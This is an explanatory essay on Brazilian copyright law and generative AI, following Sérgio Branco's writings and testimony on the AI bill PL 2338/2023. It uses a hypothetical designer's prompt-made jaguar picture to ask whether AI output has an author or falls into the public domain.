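# Sérgio Branco on authorship and the public domain for AI-generated works in Brazil

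## Sérgio Branco and the Brazilian rules on authorship

Sérgio Branco is a Brazilian copyright scholar and a co-founder and director of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio). He wrote his 2011 doctoral thesis on the public domain. A work is in the public domain when anyone may use it without permission or payment because no economic rights apply to it. The subject now also applies to generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video at a user's request. Brazil's Lei 9.610/1998 (the Copyright Law) defines the author as a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. If an AI system determined everything visible in a picture, the picture may have no author under the law, and it is then unclear whether anyone can own it. Congress has been considering a bill to regulate AI, PL 2338/2023 (the AI bill), since 2023, and Branco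 has testified twice on its copyright chapter.

### Branco's career and writings

Branco has a master's degree and a doctorate in civil law from UERJ, the State University of Rio de Janeiro. In the slides for his first hearing, *Direitos Autorais e Inteligência Artificial Generativa*, Branco (2025) lists a professorship at Ibmec, a guest post at the University of Montreal's public law research centre, and teaching and research at Sciences Po in Paris from 2023 to 2025. He also practises as a lawyer and consultant, and has postgraduate training in intellectual property and in documentary film. ITS Rio, a non-profit association, had by then worked on intellectual property and other subjects for twelve years.

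Branco Junior (Junior is part of his full name) set out his views early in *Direitos Autorais*, a teaching text for a law course at the Fundação Getulio Vargas that was online by June 2010. It goes through the Copyright Law topic by topic and describes the central problem as a balance between defending rights holders and giving society access to knowledge. He thought the statute had the balance wrong in places. Read literally, he pointed out, it forbids a person to copy a whole CD she has bought so that she can play it in the car, or to copy a book that has been out of print for years. His 2011 doctoral thesis examined what happens to works outside copyright.

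His statements on AI came later. On 10 September 2025 he spoke to the special committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, that is examining the AI bill. His main argument was about the data developers use to train AI systems. The official transcript, Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), gives it in full. He began with the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright. Under article 5(2), the extent of an author's protection depends on the law of the country where the author claims it. If a company trains a model on a Brazilian novelist's books in another country, the novelist must therefore sue there, under that country's rules. Branco reasoned that if Brazil charges heavily for training while other countries allow it for free, companies will probably train elsewhere. Brazilian authors will then receive nothing, and Brazil will have no competitive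 models of its own.

Branco wanted Congress to leave text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, mostly free. Payment would be due where rights holders had opted out or where the material needed a licence, as with articles behind a paywall. His legal argument is solid, since it follows from the treaty. His economic argument is a prediction, and he gave the deputies no figures on how much the price of training data affects where companies train. He also left open whether training reproduces works or only extracts data from them, and told the committee that it needed to understand this technical point better before deciding whether copyright was the right body of law.

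Branco returned to these themes on 3 August 2026 before the Council of Social Communication, a body attached to Congress. According to the session transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), he divided the subject into transparency, territoriality, competition and journalism. He said developers should disclose which databases they use, but nobody can list every work in them, since many photographs, for instance, have no title. He argued that mandatory licence fees would favour the largest technology companies, which can afford them, over startups and non-profit institutions, which perhaps cannot. He also described journalism as vulnerable because copyright does not cover facts, and an AI system can reproduce the commercial value of a report without copying its wording. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) summarised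 his position as seeking a balance between innovation and the protection of rights.

Both opening statements are mostly about what goes into AI systems. Branco also discussed the harm that AI output can do to existing works and their authors, and in 2025 he asked for a rule against output that substantially copies existing works. He did not say in either statement who, if anyone, is the author of a text or picture that an AI system produces. ITS Rio's website carries a paper on that question by another scholar, Luca Schirru (2019), who works from the hypothesis that products of non-human agents are in the public domain. His paper is not evidence of what Branco thinks.

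### What the Copyright Law protects

Article 7 of the Copyright Law protects "creations of the spirit" (*criações do espírito*), an old expression for the products of a person's mind. The creation must be expressed by some means or fixed in any medium, including one not yet invented. The article lists thirteen examples, from literary texts to databases, but other kinds of work can also qualify.

Branco Junior draws on legal scholarship for four conditions that a work must meet to be protected. It must belong to literature, the arts or science. It must be original, meaning that something in it distinguishes the author's work from other people's, even if similar works already exist. It must have taken an external form. Its term of protection must not have expired. Artistic merit is not required, so even a bad poem can qualify.

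Article 8 lists what the statute never protects:

- ideas, systems, methods and mathematical concepts as such
- plans or rules for mental acts, games or business
- blank forms
- laws, treaties, court decisions and other official texts
- information in common use, such as calendars
- names and titles on their own
- the commercial or industrial use of the ideas in a work

The first and last items in article 8 together distinguish an idea from its expression. Anyone may write a novel about a shepherd who travels in search of treasure, but may not copy another novelist's sentences. The article does not list machine-made material, so an argument for leaving such material unprotected has to rest on article 7 or on the definition of the author.

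Article 11 defines the author as "the natural person who creates a literary, artistic or scientific work". A second paragraph adds that the protection granted to authors may extend to legal entities in cases provided for by the statute. In his commentary on the article, Branco wrote that a company can create only through the people in it, and that those people are then the authors, since "only the human being can create". He was distinguishing people from companies, and he wrote this by 2010 at the latest, well before generative AI was in general use. His remark is consistent with the argument that a machine cannot be an author, but he was not writing about AI.

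Articles 12 and 13 deal with proof of authorship. Article 12 lets an author sign with a full name, initials, a pseudonym or any other conventional sign. Article 13 presumes that whoever appears as the author, in the way customary for that kind of work, is the author unless someone proves otherwise. A woman whose name is on the cover of a novel does not have to show that she wrote it. A rival who claims to have written it must overcome the presumption with evidence that convinces the court, such as dated drafts. The presumption only determines who has to prove what, so it does not make someone who created nothing an author.

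In Brazil, protection begins when a work takes external form, and article 18 makes it independent of registration. Article 19 allows authors to register if they wish, with the public bodies named in an earlier statute from 1973, such as the National Library for books. Registration can help to show that a work existed on a certain date, but it does not create the right. No official therefore has to examine how a work was made before its maker can claim protection, and a mistaken or false claim of authorship may go unnoticed until somebody disputes it.

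### Author and rights holder

The author of a work starts with two sets of rights. Moral rights protect the personal tie between author and work. Article 24 lists seven, including the rights to claim authorship, to have one's name on the work, to keep it unpublished, to object to changes that damage the work or one's reputation, and to withdraw it from circulation in certain circumstances. Article 27 forbids authors to sell or renounce these rights. Legal scholars class them with the rights of personality, such as those to one's name and honour, but Branco Junior notes that everyone has a name and honour from birth, while a person can exercise moral rights in a work only after creating one.

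Economic rights are the exclusive rights to exploit the work. Under article 29, anyone who wants to reproduce, translate or adapt it needs express permission in advance. These rights last for the author's life plus seventy years, counted from 1 January after the author's death, and then the work enters the public domain. The author must still be credited after the economic rights expire. In Branco's example, a new staging of a Shakespeare play needs no permission but must still credit Shakespeare.

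An author can also transfer economic rights, so the author and the rights holder (*titular*) may be different people, or a person and a company. Branco uses the novelist Paulo Coelho as an example. If Coelho sells all the economic rights in a novel to his publisher, the publisher becomes the rights holder. It decides whether a studio may film the book, collects the fee, and can sue a company that prints copies without permission. Coelho can no longer license a film himself, but he remains the author because he created the novel, and no contract can change that. His name stays on the cover, and he can object to a mutilated edition. The seventy years still run from his death, whatever happens to the publisher. If he sold only the film rights, he would keep the other economic rights, since article 31 treats each kind of use separately.

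Branco concluded from this that the law of authors' rights as a whole, despite its name, mainly protects the rights holder, who is not always the author. Fifteen years later he based a criticism of the AI bill on the same distinction.

### The AI bill

The bill began with a committee of jurists that Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up in February 2022. Pacheco introduced the text as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. According to the history that opens the 2026 Senado Federal transcript, a temporary Senate committee held hearings, considered 197 amendments and approved its version on 5 December 2024. The final entries in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) are dated 10 December, when the full Senate took up the bill. The Senate passed it and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

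The bill has moved slowly in the Chamber. In April 2025 the Chamber referred it to a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, the member who writes the report on which the others vote. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), the committee's work plan, set aside June to September 2025 for hearings, with the report and the vote to follow. Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) reported that the committee finished the year without voting. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. According to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, he did so because Ribeiro had not finished the report, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate, which must consider any changes that the deputies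 make. The report was still outstanding in August. Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, placed the bill in the Chamber on 5 November, and no news of a vote has followed. As of December 2026, only the Senate has passed the bill, and the Copyright Law of 1998 remains in force.

The copyright chapter of the Senate's version is about training. Article 62 requires developers to publish a summary of the protected material they have used. Article 63 allows some text and data mining without permission, though Branco considers this exemption too narrow. Rights holders can opt out of having their works used. Article 65 requires a company or person that develops, distributes or applies an AI system (an "AI agent" in the bill) to pay the rights holders of the works it uses.

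One of Branco's objections is that this money would go to rights holders, who may not be the authors. He told the deputies in 2025 that paying the *titulares* is correct as copyright law but does not solve the social problem. If a developer trains a system on Coelho's novel, the publisher receives the money and Coelho may get none of it. He also loses sales of his next book if readers turn to novels that the system produces. Victor Drummond, who heads Interartis, an association of about 3,000 performers, disagreed at the same hearing, according to the Câmara dos Deputados transcript. He said associations like his could pass the money directly to artists, and even modest compensation would buy food for people who now receive nothing when broadcasters reuse their performances. That is a good answer for actors with an association to collect for them, but it does less for novelists who have signed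 away all their rights. At the 2026 hearing, Schirru took up Branco's concern and proposed supplementing ordinary licences with a federal levy on large generative AI companies, with the levy's proceeds going to human creators.

All these provisions, and the dispute over who should be paid, concern people whose works already exist. The chapter has no rule on who owns AI-generated output, meaning material whose expression an AI system determined with no creative human contribution. Even if the deputies passed the Senate's text unchanged, a court would still have to decide a claim to such output under articles 7 and 11 of the Copyright Law.

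## A picture made from a prompt under Brazilian law

Suppose a designer called Helena types one line into an image generator, "a jaguar asleep in a canoe at dusk", and keeps the first picture that appears. In a second version, she rewrites the prompt sixty times over two days until a picture satisfies her. In a third, she prints that picture and paints over it by hand. In each version, a competitor prints the result on T-shirts without asking, and Helena sues. Her claim depends on whether the picture is a creation of the spirit under article 7 of the Copyright Law, and whether a natural person created it, as article 11 requires.

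The first picture is the clearest case of AI-generated output. The third is an AI-assisted work, in which a person made creative choices and used an AI system as a tool. The second could be AI-generated or AI-assisted.

### Branco's remarks on AI output

Branco has touched on this question at hearings without answering it. On 10 September 2025 he told the deputies that authors were complaining that "creations made by artificial intelligence" were replacing their work. He was reporting a complaint, so the phrase does not necessarily reflect his own view of whether a machine can create. In his closing remarks that day, according to the Câmara dos Deputados transcript, he said that publishers, record labels and production companies often hold the rights but do not create the works. He wanted authors and actors at the centre of any payment scheme. On 3 August 2026, according to the Senado Federal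 transcript, he spoke of works by "the natural persons who created them" and warned that AI "output" might displace those works. He used the language of article 11 for human works and "output" for what machines produce, which is suggestive but not a legal opinion.

At the 2025 hearing, the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, gave Branco a chance to say more when he argued that AI does not really invent anything, because a person always gives the command and that person is the one creating. "There is always a CPF" behind it, he said, meaning an individual's taxpayer number. As a rule of copyright, this would make Helena the author in all three versions. But Ribeiro was replying to a speaker who had described AI inventing sources and spreading disinformation, so his point bears more on who should answer for harm. A person can be responsible for a work without being its author, as when a dealer orders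 a forged painting from someone else. Branco spoke after Ribeiro but did not take up the point, and used his time on training, payment to creators and unfair competition.

Branco is also listed as an examiner of Oyarzábal's (2023) master's dissertation on the protection of AI outputs in art, *Os avanços da inteligência artificial na arte e a proteção dos outputs*, but an examiner need not share a candidate's conclusions. None of this settles any version of Helena's case, so the following analysis is inferred from the Copyright Law and other jurists' arguments, and is not Branco's position.

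### A single prompt

In the first version, Helena supplied the idea of an animal in a place at a time of day, and the generator produced everything a viewer sees, such as the curve of the jaguar's back, the angle of the canoe and the colour of the water. Article 8 excludes ideas from protection, so anyone may make another picture of a jaguar asleep in a canoe. Any right Helena has must be in the expression, but she determined almost none of it. The generator determined the rest, but it is not a natural person, so the picture has no author on the most direct reading of article 11.

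The prompt she wrote is eight words of plain description, so it is unlikely to be original enough to count as a literary work. Even if she had a right in the prompt, that would not give her a right in the picture.

Corrêa and Vasconcellos work at INPI, the federal patent office, which also registers computer programs. Their paper, *Direitos Autorais e obras geradas por Inteligência Artificial*, starts from the Civil Code, which recognises natural persons and legal entities. An AI system is neither. They class it as a *bem jurídico*, a thing that people can own and deal in, and conclude that it can neither hold rights nor be an author. They leave it to future legislation to decide whether copyright should cover a book that a program writes at someone's command, from data that other people supplied, when the person giving the command performed no productive intellectual act. Their paper is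 not a ruling of the office, and its only firm conclusion, that the machine cannot be the author, does not establish that Helena is.

In *Inteligência artificial e o direito autoral*, his 2019 paper for ITS Rio, Luca Schirru compares cases by how far people intervened, how autonomous the system was and how predictable the result was. His first example is *Sunspring*, a short science fiction film made for a contest with a 48-hour limit. An AI system called Benjamin wrote the screenplay after processing dozens of earlier ones, and the lyrics of a song after processing thirty thousand pop songs. The filmmakers knew they would get a science fiction script but could not foresee its plot, characters or dialogue. Schirru explains that no human could work through all the calculations in advance. Helena's single prompt is a similar case, because she could expect the picture to show a jaguar and a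 canoe but could predict little else about it.

### Many revised prompts

Schirru's other example is The Next Rembrandt, a project to produce a new painting in Rembrandt's style. The team used algorithms to study the geometry of the faces he painted and the texture of his canvases. It also decided that the painting would show a white man between thirty and forty, with facial hair, black clothes, a white collar and a hat, facing right. Schirru thinks this comes close to using AI as a tool, because the team had a specific result in mind and largely got it.

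By her sixtieth prompt, Helena is in a similar position. She has turned the jaguar to face left, moved the moon behind the trees, darkened the water and rejected fifty-nine pictures. But predictability alone does not make her an author. A client can give a portrait painter the same list of age, clothes and pose and receive exactly the portrait she expected, but the painter will still have created it. Schirru's factors help establish how much control a person had, but not whether that control amounted to creation, which article 11 requires.

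Those who would call Helena the author can rely on a definition that the lawyer Marcelo Frullani Lopes takes from the American scholar Jane Ginsburg in *Autoria de obras geradas por inteligência artificial*, a survey of the main positions. Under this definition, an author conceives the creative plan and directs its execution, while someone who merely follows orders in carrying it out is not an author. On this view, Helena is the author even though she did not foresee every detail, because she conceived the plan and directed the generator in carrying it out. Lopes also recalls that a commission set up by the US Congress compared computers to typewriters and cameras, which do not share authorship with the people who use them.

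The camera is the better comparison, since a photographer does not draw the leaves on the trees either. But a photographer chooses the viewpoint, light and moment, which determine what appears in the photograph. One prompt can produce many different pictures, and Helena did not choose the expression that differs between them. Each revision of the prompt narrows the range of possible pictures but still leaves more than one.

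Lopes suggests that article 15 of the Copyright Law could apply when AI only assists. Its first paragraph denies co-authorship to anyone who merely helps the author by revising or updating the work, or by supervising or directing its publication or presentation. A machine in the same role should not be a co-author either. This protects Helena from a rival claim on the machine's behalf, but the rule presupposes that the work already has an author, so it cannot prove that she is one. It may even count against her, because looking at drafts and asking for changes is much like what the helper in article 15 does.

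Her best argument is the narrower one that she created the composition, though not the drawing of the fur or the ripples. A court could accept this if her prompts settled where each object stands and which colours the picture uses, and it could then protect the composition alone. A T-shirt maker would then infringe by copying the whole picture, but not by taking only the jaguar's fur. Her choice of one picture out of sixty is a weaker basis for a claim, because the generator had already given each picture its form.

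A Brazilian judge could decide the second version either way. Article 11 does not specify how much a person must contribute, and Lopes, who draws on statutes, scholarship and foreign practice, cites no Brazilian judgment that does. Allan Rocha de Souza (2026), in *Criação, inteligência artificial e direitos autorais*, writes that using AI in the creative process calls into question the traditional concepts of authorship and the protected work. Helena's second picture raises doubts about both, since the court must decide whether directing a machine is creating and, if it is, which parts of the picture are hers.

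### Repainting by hand

In the third version, Helena paints a new sky, redraws the jaguar's face and adds a child holding the paddle. She is a natural person who has given her own choices a visible form, so if those choices are original, she is the author of what she painted, even though she started with a machine's picture.

It is harder to say how far her right extends. It should cover the sky, the face, the child and the way she combined them with the rest, but not the canoe, which she left unchanged. If the competitor had found the earlier file online and printed that instead, Helena would be in the same position as in the second version, and her edits would not help her.

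Lopes discusses two provisions for works that people and machines make together. Under the second paragraph of article 15, a co-author whose contribution can stand alone has full rights in it as an individual work, as long as its use does not harm the exploitation of the joint work. This suits an illustrated book with a human text and AI pictures better than Helena's canvas, where her paint lies on top of the generated image. Article 17 covers collective works, in which an organiser brings together contributions from several participants. The organiser holds the economic rights in the whole, and the individual contributions keep their own protection. A studio that assembled a film from human performances and AI scripts might rely on it. But neither provision supplies an author for the AI's part, so, as Lopes points out, someone must still determine who authored it.

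No fixed amount of repainting turns output into an AI-assisted work, either. At the 2025 hearing, Diogo Cortiz, a professor at the university PUC-SP who researches AI, criticised the AI bill for defining generative AI partly by whether it "significantly" modifies content. He said that a model can change many pixels or few, and that the number makes little difference to an engineer. The number would also be a poor guide for a copyright judge, because Helena could cover half the canvas in flat blue and add nothing original, or change the jaguar's expression with a few strokes and make the picture recognisably hers.

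### Developers, machines and new rights

If Helena did not create the first picture, the developer of the generator might claim it instead. Lopes describes a 2018 proposal by Ginsburg and Luke Budiardjo that classifies machines by how much they generate. Under it, the user is the author if the machine is an ordinary tool, and the programmer is the author if the machine is fully generative. Output from a machine in between belongs to nobody, because American law expects joint authors to collaborate at the same time and to intend joint authorship.

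The developer has a weak claim to authorship under article 11. Most developers are companies, and Schirru reads the article as never making a company an author, even where the statute gives it an author's protection. The programmers are natural persons, but they created software, and none of them had Helena's jaguar in mind. Lopes adds that if the generator is free software built by many people, it is hard to say which of them would be the author. Branco's remark about publishers and record labels also suggests that the developer's claim is weak, since a company can finance and organise creative work without creating it. But he was speaking of works by human authors and did not extend the point to AI developers.

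When a computer generates a work with no human author, British law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation as the author. Helena might qualify with a single prompt, though the developer could argue that it had made the more important arrangements. Lopes calls this fictitious authorship. Lopes also describes Annemarie Bridy's 2012 proposal to treat an AI system like an employee, so that American rules on commissioned and employed work would make someone else the author. Brazil's statute has no such fiction for computer-generated works, and a judge who applied one would be replacing the natural person who created the work with someone who didn't create it.

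Colin Davies proposed in 2011 to make the AI system the author, with a very limited legal personality. Its rights would pass immediately to a person or company. Davies thought recent systems could produce results far from anything their programmers had planned, but that leaving those results unowned would harm society. His proposal conflicts with article 11 even more plainly than the other proposals do, and Corrêa and Vasconcellos object that a machine cannot answer in court if its work injures someone.

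The remaining answer under existing law is that highly autonomous output has no author. Lopes reports that Schirru and Vanessa Ferro concluded in 2020 that current Brazilian law places such output in the public domain, and that Pedro de Perdigão Lana thought it belonged there. This is the strongest reading for Helena's first picture, because it applies article 11 as written. It is much less convincing for her third, where a person clearly created something.

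Schirru was dissatisfied with this result. In his 2020 doctoral thesis, as Lopes summarises it, he proposed a regime of "meta-appropriation" with an original rights holder but no author. The holder would have no moral rights, and the economic rights would expire sooner than under copyright. He feared that without such a regime people would hide their use of AI and developers would have too little incentive to build new systems. Ferro preferred a special right modelled on European database protection, and Ana Ramalho had suggested in 2017 a right like those of record producers and broadcasters.

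These proposals avoid the difficulty with article 11 by not requiring an author. Congress would have to enact them, and would still have to decide whether Helena or the developer would be the first holder. The incentive argument is also weaker now, since image generators have spread widely even though Brazil has no such right. Schirru's fear about concealment is the better reason for a new right.

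### Proving who made the picture

If Helena posts her first picture under her own name, article 13 presumes that she is its author. To rebut that, the T-shirt maker has to show that the generator determined the expression, but the best evidence is her prompt history, which is in her own account. If he cannot get it, he may pay her for a right she does not have, so until someone rebuts the presumption, it can be worth as much to her as authorship.

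Schirru's limited right might persuade some users to admit that they had used AI, because they would no longer lose all protection by doing so. But users who expected to escape detection would still gain by claiming full copyright, which would last longer and include moral rights.

Patent lawyers face a similar problem. Correio Braziliense's *Quando a máquina cria quem deve levar o crédito?* (2026), an opinion article by a contracts lawyer, discusses PL 303/2024, a bill that originally would have allowed AI systems to be inventors and patent holders. The article argues that the more autonomous the system, the less visible the human contribution and the greater the need to prove it. It recommends keeping prompts, model versions, data, test reports and researchers' decisions as a "chain of custody" for the invention.

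Helena's single prompt would probably defeat her first claim. Sixty dated prompts and drafts would help with the second by showing which features she had asked for and when, though the court would still have to decide whether asking for those features amounted to creating them. For the third, photographs of the canvas as she worked would be more useful than any prompt.

Labels on AI content could help the T-shirt maker in court. At the 2025 hearing, Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders asked for machine-readable marks, and Ribeiro, thinking aloud, said identification might be a way to tell when AI had made a work. Barbosa was worried about disinformation, but the T-shirt maker could also use a mark in the file to prove to a judge that an AI system had produced the image. The mark wouldn't show how much Helena had contributed, and she could lose it unintentionally by printing the picture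 to paint on it.

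## Whether a work without an author is in the public domain

If a court found that Helena's one-line picture has no author, she would lose her suit, because nobody would hold economic rights for the competitor to infringe. That finding would not settle whether the picture was in the public domain from the day she made it or was material that copyright never covered. Branco's 2011 thesis does not discuss generative AI, but it has a theory of unprotected works and a short passage on machine translation.

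### Branco's theory of the public domain

*O domínio público no direito autoral brasileiro* (Branco Júnior, 2011) begins with the documentary maker Verena Kael, who in October 2009 asked the National Library in Rio de Janeiro for copies of two photographs that a Rio newspaper had printed in 1937. An employee offered them for two reais each, but refused on learning that they were for a film. The employee sent her to the company that had bought the defunct newspaper's archive, which wanted 65 reais per photograph. The sixty-year term that applied to the photographs had run out in January 1998, so nobody could demand a licence fee. Someone told Kael this in time, and she got the copies free.

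According to Branco, anyone may adapt or sell a public-domain work for profit. An archive may charge for access to its copy, but not for the right to use the work. He classes these works as *bens de uso comum do povo* (goods for the common use of the people), a Civil Code category that includes rivers, streets and squares. Under article 14 of the Copyright Law, a person who adapts or translates a public-domain work has rights in the new version but cannot stop others from making their own.

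Branco Júnior (2011), in *Fundamentos para o domínio público no direito autoral brasileiro*, an article drawn from the thesis, gives two reasons why works should enter the public domain. The first is that authors build on earlier culture, as Shakespeare did when he based *Measure for Measure* on a play about twenty-five years older, so the public domain returns to society what society helped to make. The second is economic. A dead author cannot respond to the incentive to create that lawyers usually cite to justify exclusive rights, and most works stop earning long before their term ends. Branco cites American figures collected by William Landes and Richard Posner. Between 1883 and 1964, when US copyright lasted 28 years and renewal was cheap, holders renewed fewer than 11 per cent of registrations. Of the 10,027 books published in the United States in 1930, only 174 were still in print in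 2001.

These figures are good evidence for a shorter term but weaker evidence for no term at all, since a work that earns anything usually does so in its first years.

### Entry into the public domain and the rights that survive

Article 45 puts three kinds of work in the public domain: those whose term of protection has expired, those whose authors died without heirs, and those by unknown authors, with an exception for ethnic and traditional knowledge. Branco Júnior thinks the article is too narrow and should not be read as a complete list. He adds works made before Brazil had a copyright statute, works from countries that have no copyright treaty with Brazil, works whose holders have given up their rights, and works that never qualified for protection.

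The statute does not mention giving up rights before the copyright term ends. Branco argues that authors may renounce their economic rights, since nothing in the law prevents it, but must keep the moral rights that would outlast the term anyway. Chile and Kenya expressly allow such a renunciation, and Kenya requires it to be public and in writing. Creative Commons, an organisation that publishes standard copyright licences, offers a declaration called CC0 by which authors give up their rights as far as the law permits. Branco considers it valid in Brazil, although users there must still name the author. According to a notice on a wiki, he released his own book *O Dominio Publico no Direito Autoral Brasileiro* (2011) into the public domain. Helena could do the same with her second picture, made with sixty prompts, so that others could use it without finding out whether she ever had economic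 rights in it.

According to the thesis, some moral rights outlast the copyright term. The right to be named survives because it is also part of a person's general right to a name. The right to block every change ends with the term, since otherwise nobody could adapt an old work. Heirs can still object to changes that damage the author's honour or reputation. If an author wanted a manuscript kept secret, the heirs must respect that wish during the term. Afterwards, a court should weigh it against the benefit of publication.

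The second paragraph of article 24 makes the State responsible for defending the "integrity and authorship" of works that have fallen into the public domain. Branco assigns this task to the Ministério Público, the public prosecution service. In his view, the State may require a publisher that reissues a forgotten book with substantial changes to tell readers about them, but banning the changes would be censorship. One of his examples was an American edition of *Huckleberry Finn*, due in February 2011, that replaced a racial slur with "slave" throughout.

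### Works that never had protection

In a book on the public domain in French law that Branco cites often, Stéphanie Choisy separates works that have lost protection from creations that never had any. She puts the second kind in a *fonds commun*, or common stock, where no moral rights exist. Branco accepts that difference but finds that the law treats both kinds almost identically. He concludes that the material article 8 excludes from protection, such as ideas, statutes and calendars, is in the public domain at least in its effects.

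He then discusses two cases that he thinks could easily have been on the article 8 list, the first of which is birdsong. The film director Charly Braun paid 100 reais to use a recording of a taxan, a bird he described as a kind of wild turkey. Branco argued that Braun owed nothing, because the call belongs to everyone and the man who recorded it, who sold CDs of many birds, had at most a right in his selection. Branco also denied him the separate right that the statute gives to producers of sound recordings. That is doubtful, because article 5 defines a phonogram broadly enough to include sounds that nobody performed. The same doubt would arise over AI music, where a company might claim rights in a recording even if the song had no author.

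The second case is machine translation. American law protects only works created by human beings, so Branco reasons that software translations have no protection. He adds that the law protects a human translator largely because she reinterprets the text, and this reason does not apply when a machine does the work. Besides, anyone who enters the same text will get the same translation. The programmer has no claim either, since he could not have determined every translation in advance. A person who revises a machine translation may have rights in the revision if it is original enough, but cannot stop others from revising the same machine translation.

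The arguments about the programmer and the reviser apply well to image generators. The argument from identical results is much weaker now, because a generator can produce a different picture each time it is given the same prompt. The argument from reinterpretation is also weaker, since current models can vary tone and wording in ways that may look like a human translator's choices. The strongest remaining argument is that only people can be authors. Branco took that rule from American law in this passage, but he had said much the same about article 11.

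Branco ends by sorting intellectual works into three groups: protected works, works that never met the requirements for protection, and works in the public domain. He writes that, for practical purposes, the public domain includes everything in the second group. It takes only a short inference to place AI-generated output in that second group, which would make it free for anyone to use from the start. However, Branco wrote about translation software and has not published this conclusion about generative AI.

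### Two readings of unprotected output

On the first reading, AI output enters the public domain on the day someone generates it. Schirru worked from that hypothesis in 2019. *Obras geradas por inteligência artificial e domínio público* (2026) reaches the same result for works without a meaningful human contribution, arguing that this preserves the balance between incentive and access. On the second reading, copyright does not apply to AI output at all, just as it does not apply to a pebble.

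The wording of the statute favours the second reading. The rules on authors without heirs and on unknown authors both assume that a person created the work, and article 24 refers to works that have "fallen" into the public domain, which suits works that once had protection. However, article 33 requires the author's permission to reproduce a work outside the public domain in order to annotate or improve it. If AI output counted as such a work, there would be no author to ask. Branco's broader use of "public domain" avoids this problem, but a judge could also avoid it by holding that output is not a "work" under the statute.

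The competitor can print Helena's first picture under either reading. The choice of reading affects other matters, and the points below about them are inferred from the thesis.

The most obvious difference between the two readings concerns Article 24, but it is probably minor. On the first reading, the Ministério Público might have to act if a publisher altered a well-known AI picture and sold it as the original. On the second, it would have no such duty under the Copyright Law. The State would have no authorship to defend on either reading, since there is no author.

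A false signature is a harder problem. Branco thought a lawyer could not present a judge's ruling as his own work, even though article 8 excludes court decisions from protection, because the judge keeps the right to her name and everyone has a general duty to act in good faith. Nobody has a similar right to be named for an AI picture, so only the duty of good faith could stop Helena from signing it as her own.

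Trade marks may matter more to businesses. Branco argues that a company may use a public-domain work to identify its products but should not be able to register it for exclusive use, because everyone must remain free to use it. If this applied to AI output, a café could not register a generated logo and would have to rely on unfair competition law against a rival that copied it. On the second reading, this objection would not arise. Branco's rule is also debatable for old works. Séverine Dusollier, whose study he cites, notes that Vermeer's *Milkmaid* was held valid as a trade mark for dairy products, and considers that monopoly narrow enough to leave the painting free for other uses.

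Whether AI output is in the public domain or merely outside copyright could also affect how future legislation applies to it. Branco reads article 112 as preventing works in the public domain from returning to private control, though its text covers only certain works whose protection had expired under the 1973 statute. If Congress created a special right in AI output, a company already printing an old output could argue from the same principle that the new right should not cover that output. The argument would be weaker if the output had been outside copyright but not in the public domain.

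### The risk of a seventy-year term

If a novelist dies in 2026 and leaves heirs, the heirs hold the economic rights until 31 December 2096, after which anyone may publish the novel. A picture that an AI system generates with no human author has no term of protection under either reading, so anyone may print it the day it is made.

Article 43 could unintentionally change this. It protects anonymous works for seventy years from 1 January of the year after first publication. If someone posts the picture unsigned in 2026 and a court treats it as anonymous, it will be protected until the end of 2096, as long as the novel. Article 40 makes this worse because it lets whoever publishes an anonymous work exercise the author's economic rights, so a website could charge for licences to a picture with no author.

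Branco distinguishes anonymous works from works by unknown authors. A work is anonymous when its author chose to hide his identity, as the journalist Joe Klein did when he published the novel *Primary Colors*. An author is unknown when the attribution has been lost over time, as with *One Thousand and One Nights*. Another jurist, João Henrique da Rocha Fragoso, thinks an anonymous author counts as unknown until he comes forward. Branco says this cannot be right because article 45 would then put in the public domain the same works that article 43 protects.

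AI-generated output fits neither category, because it has no author whose name could be hidden or lost. A court that applied Branco's distinction carefully would therefore refuse it the seventy-year term. In practice, it can be hard to prove whether a work has an author, since an unsigned drawing by a person, which is protected, can look the same as an unsigned picture from a generator, which is not. A cautious publisher might avoid both or pay for both, much as Kael might have paid for photographs that were already free.

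### Objections to free use

The incentive objection is that people will invest less in AI works if rivals can copy them at once. Branco's general reply is that people created long before copyright existed and that some creators prefer free copying. Tecnobrega musicians in Pará, for example, encourage people to copy their CDs because the copies bring audiences to their shows. He also cites the jurist José de Oliveira Ascensão, who says that Portugal's perpetual copyright, in force from 1927 to 1966, led to expensive and poor editions.

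This reply is less convincing for a publisher that spends heavily on generating and checking pictures for a textbook, because it cannot earn money from concerts. The human-written text would still be protected, though, and article 7 protects a collection whose selection or arrangement is original, even if each item in it is free to use. A rival could therefore copy individual pictures but not the whole book.

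The other objection is that free output will compete with human authors. Brazil's 1973 copyright statute had a rule aimed at similar competition from old works. Anyone who used a public-domain work for profit had to pay a government council half of what the author would have received, or a tenth if the use was educational. Ascensão explained that authors' societies wanted such payments so that users would not turn to old works to avoid paying for new ones. Congress repealed the rule in 1983, and Branco welcomed the repeal because he thought a charge defeated the purpose of the public domain.

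His objection to that charge does not settle the case of AI. The stock of old novels grows slowly, and none of them was written to order for today's customers, whereas a generator can supply a new illustration for any article in seconds. But giving the output copyright would not help illustrators. The magazine would still get its picture cheaply, and could also stop others from using it. If the output stays free to use, a client who wants exclusive rights has a reason to hire a person, which gives human authors an advantage, though a small one where clients do not care about exclusivity.

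Branco's social argument also applies only partly to AI output. An AI system draws on earlier culture, so leaving its output free to use returns something to society. But many of the works used in training belong to living authors who have not been paid, and they benefit from free output no more than the rest of the public does.

### Output that copies or displaces protected works

An output without an author is not always safe to use. If a user asks a chatbot for a chapter of a recent Brazilian novel and gets three pages that copy it almost word for word, the novelist still has rights in those pages, though the user may have none.

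In the Câmara dos Deputados (2025) transcript, Branco asks Congress for an explicit rule that outputs which substantially reproduce protected works are infringements "even if the training was lawful". Article 29 already requires permission for full or partial reproduction, so the rule would mainly stop a developer from using lawful training as a defence. He does not define "substantially", so judges would have to decide how much copying is too much.

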